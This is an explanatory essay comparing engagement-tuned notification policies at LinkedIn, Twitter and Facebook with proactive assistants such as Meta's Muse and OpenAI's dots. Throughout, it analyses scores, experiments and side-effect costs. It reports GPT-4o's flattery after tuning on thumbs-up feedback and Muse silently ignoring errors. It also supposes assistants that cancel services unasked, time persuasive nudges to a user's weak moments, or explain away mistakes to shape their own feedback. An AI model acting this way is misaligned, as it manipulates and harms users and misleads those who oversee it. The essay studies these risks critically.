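# Push notifications and proactive AI assistants: where the comparison fails

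## What a notification policy decides and what a proactive assistant decides

A push notification is a short message that an app puts on a user's phone or computer without waiting for the user to open the app. Large apps could send more notifications than any user would want, so their operators use a notification policy, a rule usually learned from data, to decide whether to send a user an alert, which one to send and when. Many of these policies are engagement-tuned, meaning the operator adjusts them, through training or experiments on users, to raise measured use such as opens, visits, replies or retention (the share of users who keep coming back).

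A proactive assistant is an AI system that starts messages or tasks for a user without a new request. It may read a user's email overnight and report a problem in the morning, or begin working on the problem itself. In September 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to start conversations, Platformer's newsletter article *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* likened the feature to older products by calling it "a new feed to scroll". If proactive assistants are like those products, the long record of engagement-tuned notifications can help predict what engagement-tuned assistants would do. Whether the comparison holds depends on what each system decides.

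### The notification decision

*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a notification system that LinkedIn runs for hundreds of millions of users. It treats notification as a series of decisions about the same person, modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state.

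A step begins when a candidate notification arrives. Some candidates are urgent, such as news of a live video. Others can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary, so the system keeps them in a queue for each user and puts forward the best one every few hours. The policy then takes in the state: how many notifications the user has received since the last visit and over the past day and week, when that visit took place, the number on the app's badge, and facts from the user's profile. Its only actions are send and hold, so it has no influence on the wording of the message. Holding an urgent candidate discards it, while a queued candidate may come up again.

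The reward for one decision is a weighted sum:

reward = (a × visits) + (b × click) − (c × sent)

"Visits" is the number of times the user comes to the site before the next decision. "Click" is 1 if the user clicks on the notification, and "sent" is 1 if the system sends it; otherwise each is 0. LinkedIn's engineers choose the weights a, b and c. With invented weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, a notification that gets a click and leads to one visit gives a reward of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A notification that the user ignores, with no visit, gives −0.2. If the system holds the notification back and the user visits once anyway, the reward is 1. Sending therefore increases the reward only when it brings enough extra visits and clicks to outweigh the deduction for sending.

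Training aims at the total of these rewards over time:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and a lower value gives less weight to the future. The sum matters because a visit may come hours or days after a notification, and may result as much from the five earlier notifications as from the last one. The sum also lets the policy give up a click today to gain visits next week. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that pursuing immediate responses can harm long-term engagement.

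LinkedIn's engineers collected a week of data from a small percentage of users, adding some random choices to the existing policy so they could see the effects of different decisions. They trained new policies on this data rather than on live users, because a half-trained policy might send too many messages and damage users' trust in the company. Then they compared the most promising policies with the old one in an experiment on part of the user base. "Tuning on user reactions" means roughly this cycle of logging, training and live comparison.

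The formula has no separate term for a user disabling notifications. A disable affects the reward only indirectly, through lost visits and clicks. Disabling notifications is an opt-out signal, meaning an act of muting, disabling, revoking access or quitting that indicates the system overstepped. Prabhakar and colleagues count disables among the responses to notifications and mention that operators often set limits on them.

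### Muse and dots in December 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that did research without being asked and delivered updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. A year later, Meta and OpenAI each released an assistant that can also carry out tasks.

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and has since extended it to Canada and, in November, to the United Kingdom. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and the user talks to it in one continuous chat. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that Muse remembers what matters to a person, makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the person closes the app, and gets back in touch when something changes or when it needs approval. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), if a user connects an email account, Muse can review the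 mail without being asked and report anything important.

Muse can access the email, calendar and shopping apps that a user connects. Meta connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically for users who keep their accounts in the same Accounts Centre. The list of apps is not fixed. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, explained in The Indian Express interview *‘User should always be in control’* (2026) that Muse can also write a connector for an app that lacks one.

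OpenAI announced dots on 29 September 2026, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer. OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans and left most of Europe out of the consumer release. On 2 December it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The catalogue of plugins, which connect dots to other apps, had grown from more than 4,000 at launch to more than 10,000.

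OpenAI lists many things that a dot may start. It may catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It may notice that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. At work, it may find a sales lead overnight or draft follow-up messages to customers who have gone quiet. These are the company's own examples and don't show how often a dot gets such things right.

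A dot's background work, done before anyone has made a request, is narrower. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages on this "proactive research". A dot may read the sources that the user has connected and keep notes for itself. Its tools for this research don't let it directly write to anyone else, change anything in a connected app, or operate a browser or a computer. This is read-only initiative, meaning that the assistant may look things up unasked but may not send, change or buy anything. The limit applies only to the research. If a dot finds something worth acting on, its ordinary rules for actions apply. It can also run checks on a schedule that the user set up weeks earlier.

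The two companies give users different ways to set how much an assistant does unasked. Muse relies mainly on settings. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) reports that users can adjust how proactive Muse is, and Meta lets them choose how often it checks in, which services it may only read, and how long a permission lasts. Every purchase needs the user's approval. Meta is less consistent about email. In its launch post, it says Muse checks with the user before sending an email, but its UK announcement requires approval "every time" only for purchases and lets users turn off approval requests for other tasks.

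Part of the setting changes automatically. Shah told The Indian Express that Muse starts out conservative and, as it learns what a user wants, "might decide whether to ask each time or act on its own".

Users control a dot mostly by writing instructions. OpenAI's Custom Rules loosen or tighten what a dot may do independently, though they cannot lift the read-only limit on its background research. Users can also pause a dot or delete tasks. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* gives examples of instructions, such as reporting only price drops of 20% or more and sending nothing non-urgent between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. OpenAI also adjusts how independently dots act. It reports that since September it has made them less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given.

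### Four grades of initiative

Initiative is what the assistant does unasked. It has four grades, based on how far the assistant goes before the user gets involved: alert, suggest, prepare and act. A cancellation that the user has just approved therefore counts as "prepare", even though the assistant carries it out.

For example, OpenAI wrote in its December announcement that a dot might flag a subscription "that's quietly gone up in price". Suppose a video service has raised its monthly charge from $12 to $15 and the user has not noticed.

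| Grade | What the assistant does unasked | Result if the user never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reports that the price has gone from $12 to $15 | The subscription continues at $15 |
| Suggest | Recommends switching to a rival service at $10 | The subscription continues at $15 |
| Prepare | Drafts the cancellation and asks the user to approve it | The subscription continues at $15, and a draft is waiting |
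| Act | Cancels the subscription and reports that it has done so | The subscription is over |

The right-hand column changes only in the last row. In the rows above it, an assistant with bad judgement wastes the user's time, but nothing changes if the user ignores it. In the last row, the assistant is allowed to act, so the user has to step in afterwards to restore things to how they were.

The grades of initiative also require different access. An assistant only needs to read a bank statement or an inbox to issue the alert. It must search for rival services and compare them to make the suggestion. It may have to open the account page to prepare the cancellation, and it needs permission to change the account before it can cancel. A user who grants only read access therefore limits how much initiative the assistant can take, however well it knows the user's tastes.

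Ordinary notifications fall in the top two rows of the table. An app can report a price rise or word its message as a recommendation, but a policy that can only send or hold messages cannot draft a cancellation or carry one out. Muse and dots cover every row, but the last applies only if the user has given permission in advance and the company does not require new approval. Tom's Guide advises users to write their own rule that the assistant must not cancel services without permission.

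In the top row, the products already feel alike to some users. Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* describes connecting Muse to the usual accounts and receiving "a slew of hopeful notifications" about emails that would otherwise have gone unread or been deleted. This is one person's experience over a couple of weeks, but people often make the same complaint about apps.

### From notifications to assistants

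The case for treating notifications as a forecast can be set out in four steps.

1. A notification policy and a proactive assistant both choose when to intervene unasked.
2. A company can tune both of them on how users react.
3. Tuning on user reactions gave notifications known faults.
4. So tuning on user reactions will give assistants the same faults, to the same degree and with the same remedies.

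Step 1 is true of Muse and dots as their makers describe them. Both systems decide when to intervene, though an assistant also chooses how much initiative to take and writes its own message.

Step 2 is only the claim that such tuning is possible, and the evidence for it is good. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, describes dots as learning continuously from feedback. Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they opt out, though it excludes interactions that contain private messages such as emails. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* provides more specific evidence, but second-hand. It relays a *TIME* investigation, according to which Muse infers what kind of prompt works best on a user. In one internal example, a user responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Muse's instructions also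 let it share lessons about which nudges are persuasive, with identifying details removed. Meta did not dispute the findings.

None of this shows that either company tunes its assistant for engagement. An assistant that learns "do not bother me about rises under $5" is learning from a user's reaction, but it interrupts the user less as a result. It becomes tuned for engagement when the company scores its unasked help by replies, approvals, daily use or renewals and adjusts it to raise the score. Neither Meta's launch post nor OpenAI's December announcement states how the company judges unasked help. Both companies still have commercial reasons to watch usage. Dots come with paid plans that users must keep renewing. Muse is free for most people and has no advertising, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta is exploring commerce as a further source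 of revenue.

Step 3 concerns the record of notification systems, including the penalties and limits that operators added to stop their policies from sending too much. Even if step 3 is correct, step 4 follows only if tuning on users' reactions produces the same results in assistants as in notification systems. That assumption is doubtful because assistants take actions with side effects, write persuasive text, and can shape the feedback used to tune them. Any of these differences could make an assistant worse than the notification record suggests, or easier to control.

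A side effect is a change that an unrequested action causes to something other than the user's attention, and that the action's target measure does not count. Suppose that a company tunes its assistant on friendly replies, and that the assistant cancels the $15 subscription. The user writes back with thanks, and the score goes up. On Friday the user's daughter finds that she can no longer watch her series, and the user learns that the old account had a rate the service no longer offers to new customers. The score doesn't count either loss, and muting the assistant won't undo them. LinkedIn's remedy of penalizing each message would not help much, because a single cancellation adds very little volume. But the video service and the assistant's own log both record the cancellation, so an outsider can check it more easily than an evening of broken concentration. A company can also rule out unapproved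 cancellations altogether, whereas it could hardly rule out distraction while still sending notifications.

The assistant's ability to write messages matters even if it only makes suggestions. LinkedIn's policy decides whether to send an existing message, while an assistant can write one for a single reader, drawing on that reader's mail and past conversations. It could simply report a rise of $3 a month. Or it could mention the user's worry about the rent, at the hour when this user tends to agree to things, and so get a "yes" that the figure alone would not have. But the same ability lets it explain that the rise comes to $36 a year, say what the user would lose by leaving, and answer questions about both, so that the user decides with better information than any notification offers.

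The last difference is in feedback shaping, which is a system's influence, intended or not, on the user reactions later used to tune it. A notification policy has some of this influence, because the timing and number of its messages affect who clicks and who gives up. An assistant can also influence reactions through conversation. It can explain away a mistake before the user opens the settings, or word an approval request so that agreeing takes less effort than refusing. If tuning rewarded such habits, few users would opt out, and the company could mistake their staying for satisfaction. But conversation also lets users say what was wrong. When someone disables a notification, LinkedIn can tell that they had had enough, but not what bothered them. A user who writes "tell me about price rises, but never cancel anything" to an assistant can correct one habit without losing the rest of its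 help.

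## What engagement tuning rewards, and what stops it from going too far

Without restraint, a notification policy tuned for engagement would send a great many alerts, because nearly every alert has some chance of bringing a user back to the app. Users' reactions limit the number, because people who get too many alerts start to ignore them, and some mute them or turn them off. Once a user turns notifications off, the company loses every visit that later alerts would have produced. But this loss limits the policy only if it counts in the score engineers use to tune it.

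### When holding an alert back raises the score

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter (now X) chose which notifications to send. At regular intervals, its system ranked the posts it could send to each user, picked the best one and estimated the chance that the user would open the notification. A policy then determined whether to send it, and a daily limit capped the total.

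Suppose the score counts only whether the user opens the current notification. Holding it back always scores 0. Even a poor notification has a small chance of being opened, so sending it always scores higher on average. O'Brien and colleagues call a policy based on this score myopic, because the score leaves out everything that happens later.

Their alternative also counts future opens, with a discount factor like the one in LinkedIn's formula. That requires estimating how today's notification changes the user's later behaviour. The engineers used the first half of each user's notification log to measure that person's usual open rate. In the second half, they counted how many notifications in a row the user had opened or ignored. People opened more than usual after opening several in a row, and less than usual after ignoring several.

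The pattern could mislead. Someone who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends would produce the same streaks even if no notification had any effect on the next. The engineers therefore assumed that only a fraction of the pattern, which they called κ (kappa), was cause and effect:

chance of an open = predicted chance × [1 + κ × (f − 1)]

Here f compares the open rate at the user's current streak with the usual rate, averaged over users of the same type. If κ is 0, streaks have no effect and the policy reduces to the myopic one.

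A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a positive κ leads to fewer alerts. A user will get ten more notifications this week and normally opens one in ten, so they should bring one open in total. Opening the present notification would raise that total by 5%, and ignoring it would lower it by 5%. If p is the chance that the user opens the present one, then:

gain from sending = p × 1.05 − (1 − p) × 0.05 = 1.1p − 0.05

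The gain is positive only when p is above about 4.5%, so the policy should hold back any notification with a lower p. If the engineers assume that only half the effect is causal, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. How much the policy holds back depends on that assumption, and Twitter had to try several values of κ on real users.

This calculation accounts for people who stop paying attention, a much milder reaction than disabling notifications, but not for opt-outs. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that a user may open a notification without getting anything of value from it. Looking further ahead corrects one error in the score but doesn't change its target, and it can also reward a system for changing the user's habits.

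### What Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook found

Twitter ran its experiment for 33 days. The comparison group kept the existing rule, which sent a notification if the predicted chance of an open exceeded a threshold that engineers had set through earlier trials. Some groups received everything up to the daily limit, and others had the new model-based policy with different values of κ.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes LinkedIn's test of a different method on notifications that can wait. The old policy estimated how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit and sent it if the relative gain exceeded a threshold. A rise from 20% to 23%, for example, is a gain of 15%. Finding a good threshold took one to three weeks of live trials. The new policy instead learned from a week of logged decisions to maximize visits,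 counting later ones less. Both policies used the same information about each user, which made the comparison fair.

Prabhakar and colleagues trained two versions of the LinkedIn system described earlier, whose reward includes a deduction for every message, and used conservative Q-learning in only one. Training on logs tends to overrate choices that rarely appear in the logs, because no live result corrects the estimate. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the estimated value of those choices.

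| Policy, against the one already in use | Notifications sent | Share opened or clicked | Use of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, send everything | +16.78% | −11.97% | Daily users +0.41% |
| Twitter, send everything, daily limit raised by two | +24.95% | −15.52% | Daily users +0.50% |
| Twitter, model-based, κ = 0.2, daily limit raised by two | −5.79% | +7.96% | Daily users +0.20% |
| Twitter, model-based, κ = 0.4 | −13.08% | +14.48% | Daily users −0.34% |
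| LinkedIn, notifications that can wait | −3.49% | +4.53% | Visits +0.30% |
| LinkedIn, wider system, plain version | +7.72% | −7.79% | Weekly users −0.69% |
| LinkedIn, wider system, conservative version | −1.73% | +2.26% | Visits +0.24%, weekly users +0.18% |

Three of these policies sent fewer notifications and still increased use. The increases are small, but LinkedIn's percentages cover the whole site, including people who would have visited anyway, and Prabhakar and colleagues consider them a significant gain for the business. LinkedIn fully deployed both of its successful policies.

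The Twitter rows give less support to the idea that tuning corrects itself. Sending everything also raised the number of daily users, by at least twice as much as the best model-based policy did. A company that tracked only daily users for 33 days would have chosen to send everything. The policy with κ = 0.4 cut notifications by 13% and lost daily users. Twitter's engineers preferred a policy between these two because they also tracked the open rate and how many people kept notifications switched on.

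That last number is the opt-out signal, and in the group with the highest limit it was 0.08% lower than under the existing rule, a difference too small to tell from chance. Users rarely change the setting, so even a month-long experiment at Twitter couldn't show whether extra alerts were driving people to turn them off. The result was clearer for a related signal at LinkedIn, where users "unfollowed" notifications 4.37% less often under the new policy. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of that drop to the lower volume, but their test lasted one week, and they note that the effects over a year remain unmeasured.

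A 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, *Notifications: why less is more*, covers a longer period. It describes an experiment in which Facebook sent a group of users far fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, but over the longer run the loss reversed, and users ended up more satisfied and used the app more. Meta had an incentive to publish this result, and outsiders can't check it. Still, it fits the idea that annoyance builds up slowly and that short trials miss it.

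So the record supports the claim that tuning on user reactions led to a known fault in notifications, which is sending too many. It also shows that fixing this took work. Both versions of LinkedIn's wider system had the same deduction for every message, but the plain version still sent 7.72% more and lost weekly users. When the engineers gave visits more weight in the reward, the policies they trained sent more messages. In a simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies from the same data, and only 38 did better than the policy that had produced the data. LinkedIn avoided bad policies by evaluating them first and tracking measures outside the reward.

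### Which kinds of initiative annoy people

This correction is possible because users see alerts as they arrive and can react at once. The same is true of an assistant's suggestions, and people do find them disruptive. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to program with three versions of an AI assistant. One waited for a request, another stepped in on its own based on what the person was doing in the code editor, and the third also stepped in but showed where it was working and what it was responding to. People worked more efficiently with the assistants that stepped in, but the interruptions broke up their work. Showing the assistant's presence and context reduced the disruption. The study was small and too short to show who would have switched the assistant off.

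In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) expects users of Muse and dots to do just that if the assistants become too forward, or if their suggestions reveal an unsettling knowledge of the person's life. Siegler, an investor and blogger who was testing both products, thought they had struck a fair balance. He also considers unasked messages the key to keeping users, because many arrive with one idea to try and then can't think of anything else to ask. Instinct, a startup with a rival assistant, messaged its users from the beginning to tell them what the assistant could do. If Siegler is right, a company that tunes for retention has the same problem as LinkedIn, since it loses users who have run out of ideas if it sends too few messages and users who want to be left alone if it sends too many.

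A silent background action differs from a notification because it interrupts nobody. Suppose an assistant with permission to tidy a user's inbox unsubscribes from mailing lists the user seldom opens, including the one from their child's school. Twitter's calculation lowers its estimate for the next notification when the user ignores an unwelcome one, but it would get no such signal here because the user never sees the action. The first sign of trouble comes two months later, when the user misses a parents' evening, and by then they may not connect it with the assistant. A policy that learns from one week of data could not detect the connection.

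Trying to avoid annoyance could even make matters worse. An approval request is also an interruption, and users who get too many may mute the assistant. A notification policy can reduce annoyance only by sending less, but an assistant can do it by asking for approval less often while doing just as much, which moves some of its work from "prepare" to "act". Users often want this, and OpenAI presents dots' fewer repeated permission requests as an improvement. But a company that tuned for fewer complaints about approval requests could go too far, because those complaints would fall whether or not the extra actions were good. Purchases are an exception for now, since both Meta and OpenAI require the user to approve each one.

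Both companies also let users see background activity. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a profile screen that shows a dot's work in progress, what it is monitoring and its recent results. Meta says every action by Muse leaves an audit trail, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). Someone who reads these records may find the lost mailing list within a day. But checking takes effort, and people hand such chores to an assistant because they don't want to think about them.

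However, one bad action by an assistant can end its relationship with a user who might barely notice one bad alert. A person whose assistant sends an embarrassing email may disconnect the email account, calendar and payment card and cancel the subscription, all in the same afternoon. Siegler thinks that a single breach of trust could finish a whole service. Such losses would hurt the company far more than a muted notification, which ought to make any sensible product team cautious.

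The penalty is heavy but rare, which makes it hard to detect through tuning. In a month-long trial with 10,000 users, for example, a new habit might cause a disaster for one user in 5,000. Both affected users would quit, but two departures would not stand out among the ordinary cancellations. The other 9,998 users would each save a few minutes and use the assistant slightly more, so the trial would count in favour of the habit. Twitter had the same trouble detecting a change in who switched notifications off, and the stakes there were lower.

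The risk of a disaster restrains managers more effectively than it restrains trained policies. A manager can foresee that an assistant might send an embarrassing email, and can forbid it from sending email without approval before any user is harmed. Press coverage adds pressure, because people who read about an accident may disconnect their own accounts. Both restraints depend on someone at the company deciding that a risk matters even though the trial's figures look good.

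### Whether companies tune assistants for engagement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It said that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

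The warning signs before the launch were weak. In trials, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched it anyway. In an earlier post about the episode, OpenAI concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Twitter's engineers had made the same point about a policy that counts only the next open.

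The GPT-4o episode shows that tuning a conversational AI on user reactions can produce a fault that users reward at first. It is weaker evidence about engagement tuning, because a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply and doesn't measure visits or retention. GPT-4o was also answering requests, so the episode isn't evidence about when an assistant should step in unasked. Public complaints got the update withdrawn within days, much faster than a slow loss of users would have, but people could complain because the flattery was in the replies they read. They would not see an unasked action taken in the background.

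Meta's chatbots are a more direct example. In July 2025, Business Insider's *Leaked docs show how Meta is training its chatbots to message you first* described guidelines for the contractors who helped train them. The chatbots, which users could customize in Meta's AI Studio, followed up on past conversations without a new request, and the guidelines listed re-engagement and retention among the aims. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and required it to stop if its first follow-up got no reply. Meta was thus aiming for engagement while capping volume much as notification teams do. These chatbots predate Muse by more than a year, and the leak doesn't show how Meta tunes the newer assistant.

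The evidence about Muse comes mostly from what Meta tells investors. On the company's earnings call of 21 October 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited daily use and retention as signs of success. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* (2026), he said that around 25% of users used Muse daily, more than twice the share that Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had when it started. Almost any consumer company would quote such figures. They show what Meta's leaders watch, but Meta could use a different score to adjust the messages Muse sends unprompted.

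Meta's revenue plans suggest a slightly different incentive. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that by October the company had decided to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Shopping was already the most common use. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026) puts the average purchase at $200, though Asianet Newsable reports more narrowly that more than a quarter of users average over $200. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per American user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each.

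A sales fee depends on a completed purchase, not on how long the user stays, so tuning for fees might produce an assistant that seldom bothers anyone. It could make just two suggestions a month, both when the user is likely to buy, and hardly anyone would mute it. Neither the message count nor the opt-out rate would reveal a problem. The user would still have to approve each purchase, but that approval wouldn't establish whether the suggestion served the user or the shop.

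Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. The Next Web points out that this is a policy, which Meta could revoke. Meta has promised a confidential version in which it couldn't see into a user's workspace, and that would enforce part of the policy with a technical barrier.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do. It also said that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a measure of engagement, so a product adjusted to increase them is engagement-tuned even if the company ignores time spent. The post also predates dots by more than a year.

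Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for dots, so OpenAI has no reason to prolong a task, because it gains nothing directly from an extra hour of use. But it does gain when a subscriber renews. A dot that quietly prevents problems might look idle to the subscriber, while one that reports every small saving regularly reminds them of its worth. Tuning for renewals could therefore favour the reports even where the quiet work was more useful.

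In November 2026, OpenAI also introduced LifeVal, an evaluation of whether its agents finish everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Tuning for results on a test like this would be an alternative to tuning for engagement. But users would normally ask for these tasks, and doing them well is a separate skill from judging whether to start one uninvited.

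Public evidence shows that Meta and OpenAI both track how often people return, and that both earn more when people stay. According to press reports, Muse also learns which kinds of nudge work on a particular person. Neither company has published how it scores messages or actions that users didn't ask for. If either did, outsiders could see whether a reply counts as a success, whether a revoked permission counts as a failure, and how many weeks the company keeps counting after an action.

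### The price of an unasked task

Sending one more alert costs a company almost nothing, so LinkedIn's engineers had to build a penalty for each message into their reward. When an assistant does work nobody asked for, somebody must pay for the computing.

Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters in November that dots were "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given the same reason for first limiting dots to the $100-a-month plan, though he also wanted to learn how people would use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Engadget reports that Meta's Muse also costs significantly more to run than the company's other services, and Zuckerberg said that Muse's computing needs would slow its expansion abroad (TheWrap, 2026, *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal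 Fees Is a Blip*).

Cost can lead a company to cut back its assistant's activity without waiting for users to find it annoying, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Grok Bot, a rival assistant. Grok Bot appeared in August 2026, and by early November paying subscribers were complaining that they had used up their weekly allowance days before it renewed. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* (2026). Grok's official account attributed the change to adjusted allocations, and said that a separate fault in the usage display had exaggerated the readings for many users.

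Notification policies never had a limit like this. It covers silent work as well as messages, and gives users a reason to care about work they don't see. OpenAI counts tasks that a dot starts in Codex, its coding tool, or in ChatGPT Work towards the subscriber's usage allowance. A dot that ran unnecessary jobs there could leave its owner with too little allowance for their own requests. Some Grok Bot subscribers have asked for a clearer display of how much each task uses.

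But computing costs have little to do with harm. A one-line nudge to buy something costs very little to generate, while a careful comparison of ten insurance policies costs much more. Cancelling a service takes a few clicks, but checking first whether anyone in the household still uses it means searching months of messages. A company trying to save money could keep sending nudges and cancel services without checking, while dropping the insurance comparisons.

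Cost is also becoming less of a limit. In November OpenAI began to route some of dots' tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's own figures costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Forlini reports that OpenAI credited efficiency gains when it opened dots to the $20 plan. Zuckerberg wants to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Suppose an unrequested search for shopping deals costs 30 cents and brings the company an average of 5 cents in fees and renewals. No company would run such a search for long at that loss. At one-seventh of the cost, a little over 4 cents, the search would make a profit, even though it would be no more useful to the customer.

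## Actions with side effects

An unwanted search for shopping deals costs the company a few cents but doesn't affect the user, whereas an unwanted cancellation changes the user's affairs. That change is a side effect as long as the company doesn't count it in the score it uses to tune the assistant.

If the company subtracts the user's losses from the score, tuning will tend to reduce them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, describes a test based on this principle. Testers plant changes that belong to the user in coding tasks, and on one measure, a model succeeds only if it completes the task without overwriting them. But a test like this detects only the kinds of damage its designers thought to include.

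### Four properties of a side effect

Some actions are harder to undo than others. A user can delete an unwanted calendar entry in a second, but reopening a cancelled subscription takes a few minutes, and the old rate may be gone. Nobody can make a stranger forget a home address. Information is hard to take back even when the assistant only reads it. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who points out that a user can withdraw an assistant's access to a credit card but can't take back the transactions it has already seen.

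An assistant's side effects can also reach people who never chose to use it. A notification goes to the person who installed the app, but an assistant with access to email and shopping accounts regularly deals with other people. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), a Reuters report on the launch, notes that such access raises the stakes for people on the receiving end as well as for users. Those people can't mute the assistant or revoke its permissions, and their annoyance affects the company's score only if it changes what the user does.

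How long damage goes unnoticed affects how far it spreads and whether anyone connects it with the assistant. Around the time of the launch, a Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. According to an internal post that Reuters saw, Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. A user in that position may not realize that Muse has stopped watching until the tickets are gone.

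An alert does most of its harm by distracting the user or by leading them to do something they regret, such as cancelling a service because the alert gave the wrong price. The user can still check the bill before cancelling. If the assistant cancels the service itself, the harm happens without anyone having to do anything further.

### Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess

An assistant that acts unasked has to guess what the user wants, and researchers still draw on a rule for this from Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

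The rule compares the results of acting and not acting, both when the user wants the action and when they don't. Let p be the probability that the user wants it. The benefit b is how much better off a user who wants the action is if the system takes it. The cost c is how much worse off the action leaves a user who doesn't want it. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

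which rearranges to:

p > c / (b + c)

Horvitz describes the threshold as the point where two lines cross on a graph, and the formula follows from his equations. A system doesn't have to calculate the threshold. Horvitz notes that when designers or users set one directly, their choice implies some judgement of drawbacks and benefits. The same is true of a threshold learned in training.

The Twitter example has the same form, with b equal to 1.05 opens and c equal to 0.05 opens. Twitter records opens, so its score can include both quantities.

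The price rise on the video subscription shows what changes when the assistant can act. The numbers are again invented and measure benefit to the user.

| Unasked step | Benefit if wanted (b) | Cost if unwanted (c) | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the user to the price rise | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Cancel the subscription | 5 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Cancel, with only 5 of the 45 units of cost in the score | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

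An unwanted alert distracts the user for a moment, so a one-in-five chance of being useful is enough to justify sending it. If the assistant cancels a subscription the user wanted to keep, the user loses the old rate and spends an hour with customer service, and their daughter misses an evening of her series. The assistant should therefore be at least 90% sure that the user wants to cancel before it does so.

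In the last row, the company tunes on the user's replies and on how much they use the assistant over the following week. The annoyed user sends a curt reply and uses the assistant a little less, which the score counts as 5 units of harm. The score omits the other 40 because the daughter never writes to the assistant and the higher rate appears on bills for years. Tuning therefore lowers the threshold to 0.5.

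Suppose the assistant makes ten such cancellations, each with a 70% chance of being what the user wants. On average, seven are welcome and bring a total benefit of 35. The other three do 45 units of harm each, or 135 in all, leaving users 100 units worse off. But the score includes only 15 units of harm, so it rises by 20. Whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.9, the assistant acts against the user's interest and its score goes up.

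Overstating the benefit lowers the threshold too. If a rival video service paid the company a fee for each new customer, and the score included the fee as another 5 units of benefit, the threshold would drop to 5/(10 + 5), or one in three.

An incomplete score does less damage when the system can only send alerts. If the score included the same share of an alert's harm, one-ninth, the threshold for sending it would drop from 20% to just under 3%, and the user would receive many useless messages. But an alert that barely passed the lower threshold would leave the user about 0.2 units worse off on average, compared with 20 for a cancellation that barely passed 50%. More than ninety of these alerts would be needed to do as much harm as one cancellation, and the user would probably mute the app before then.

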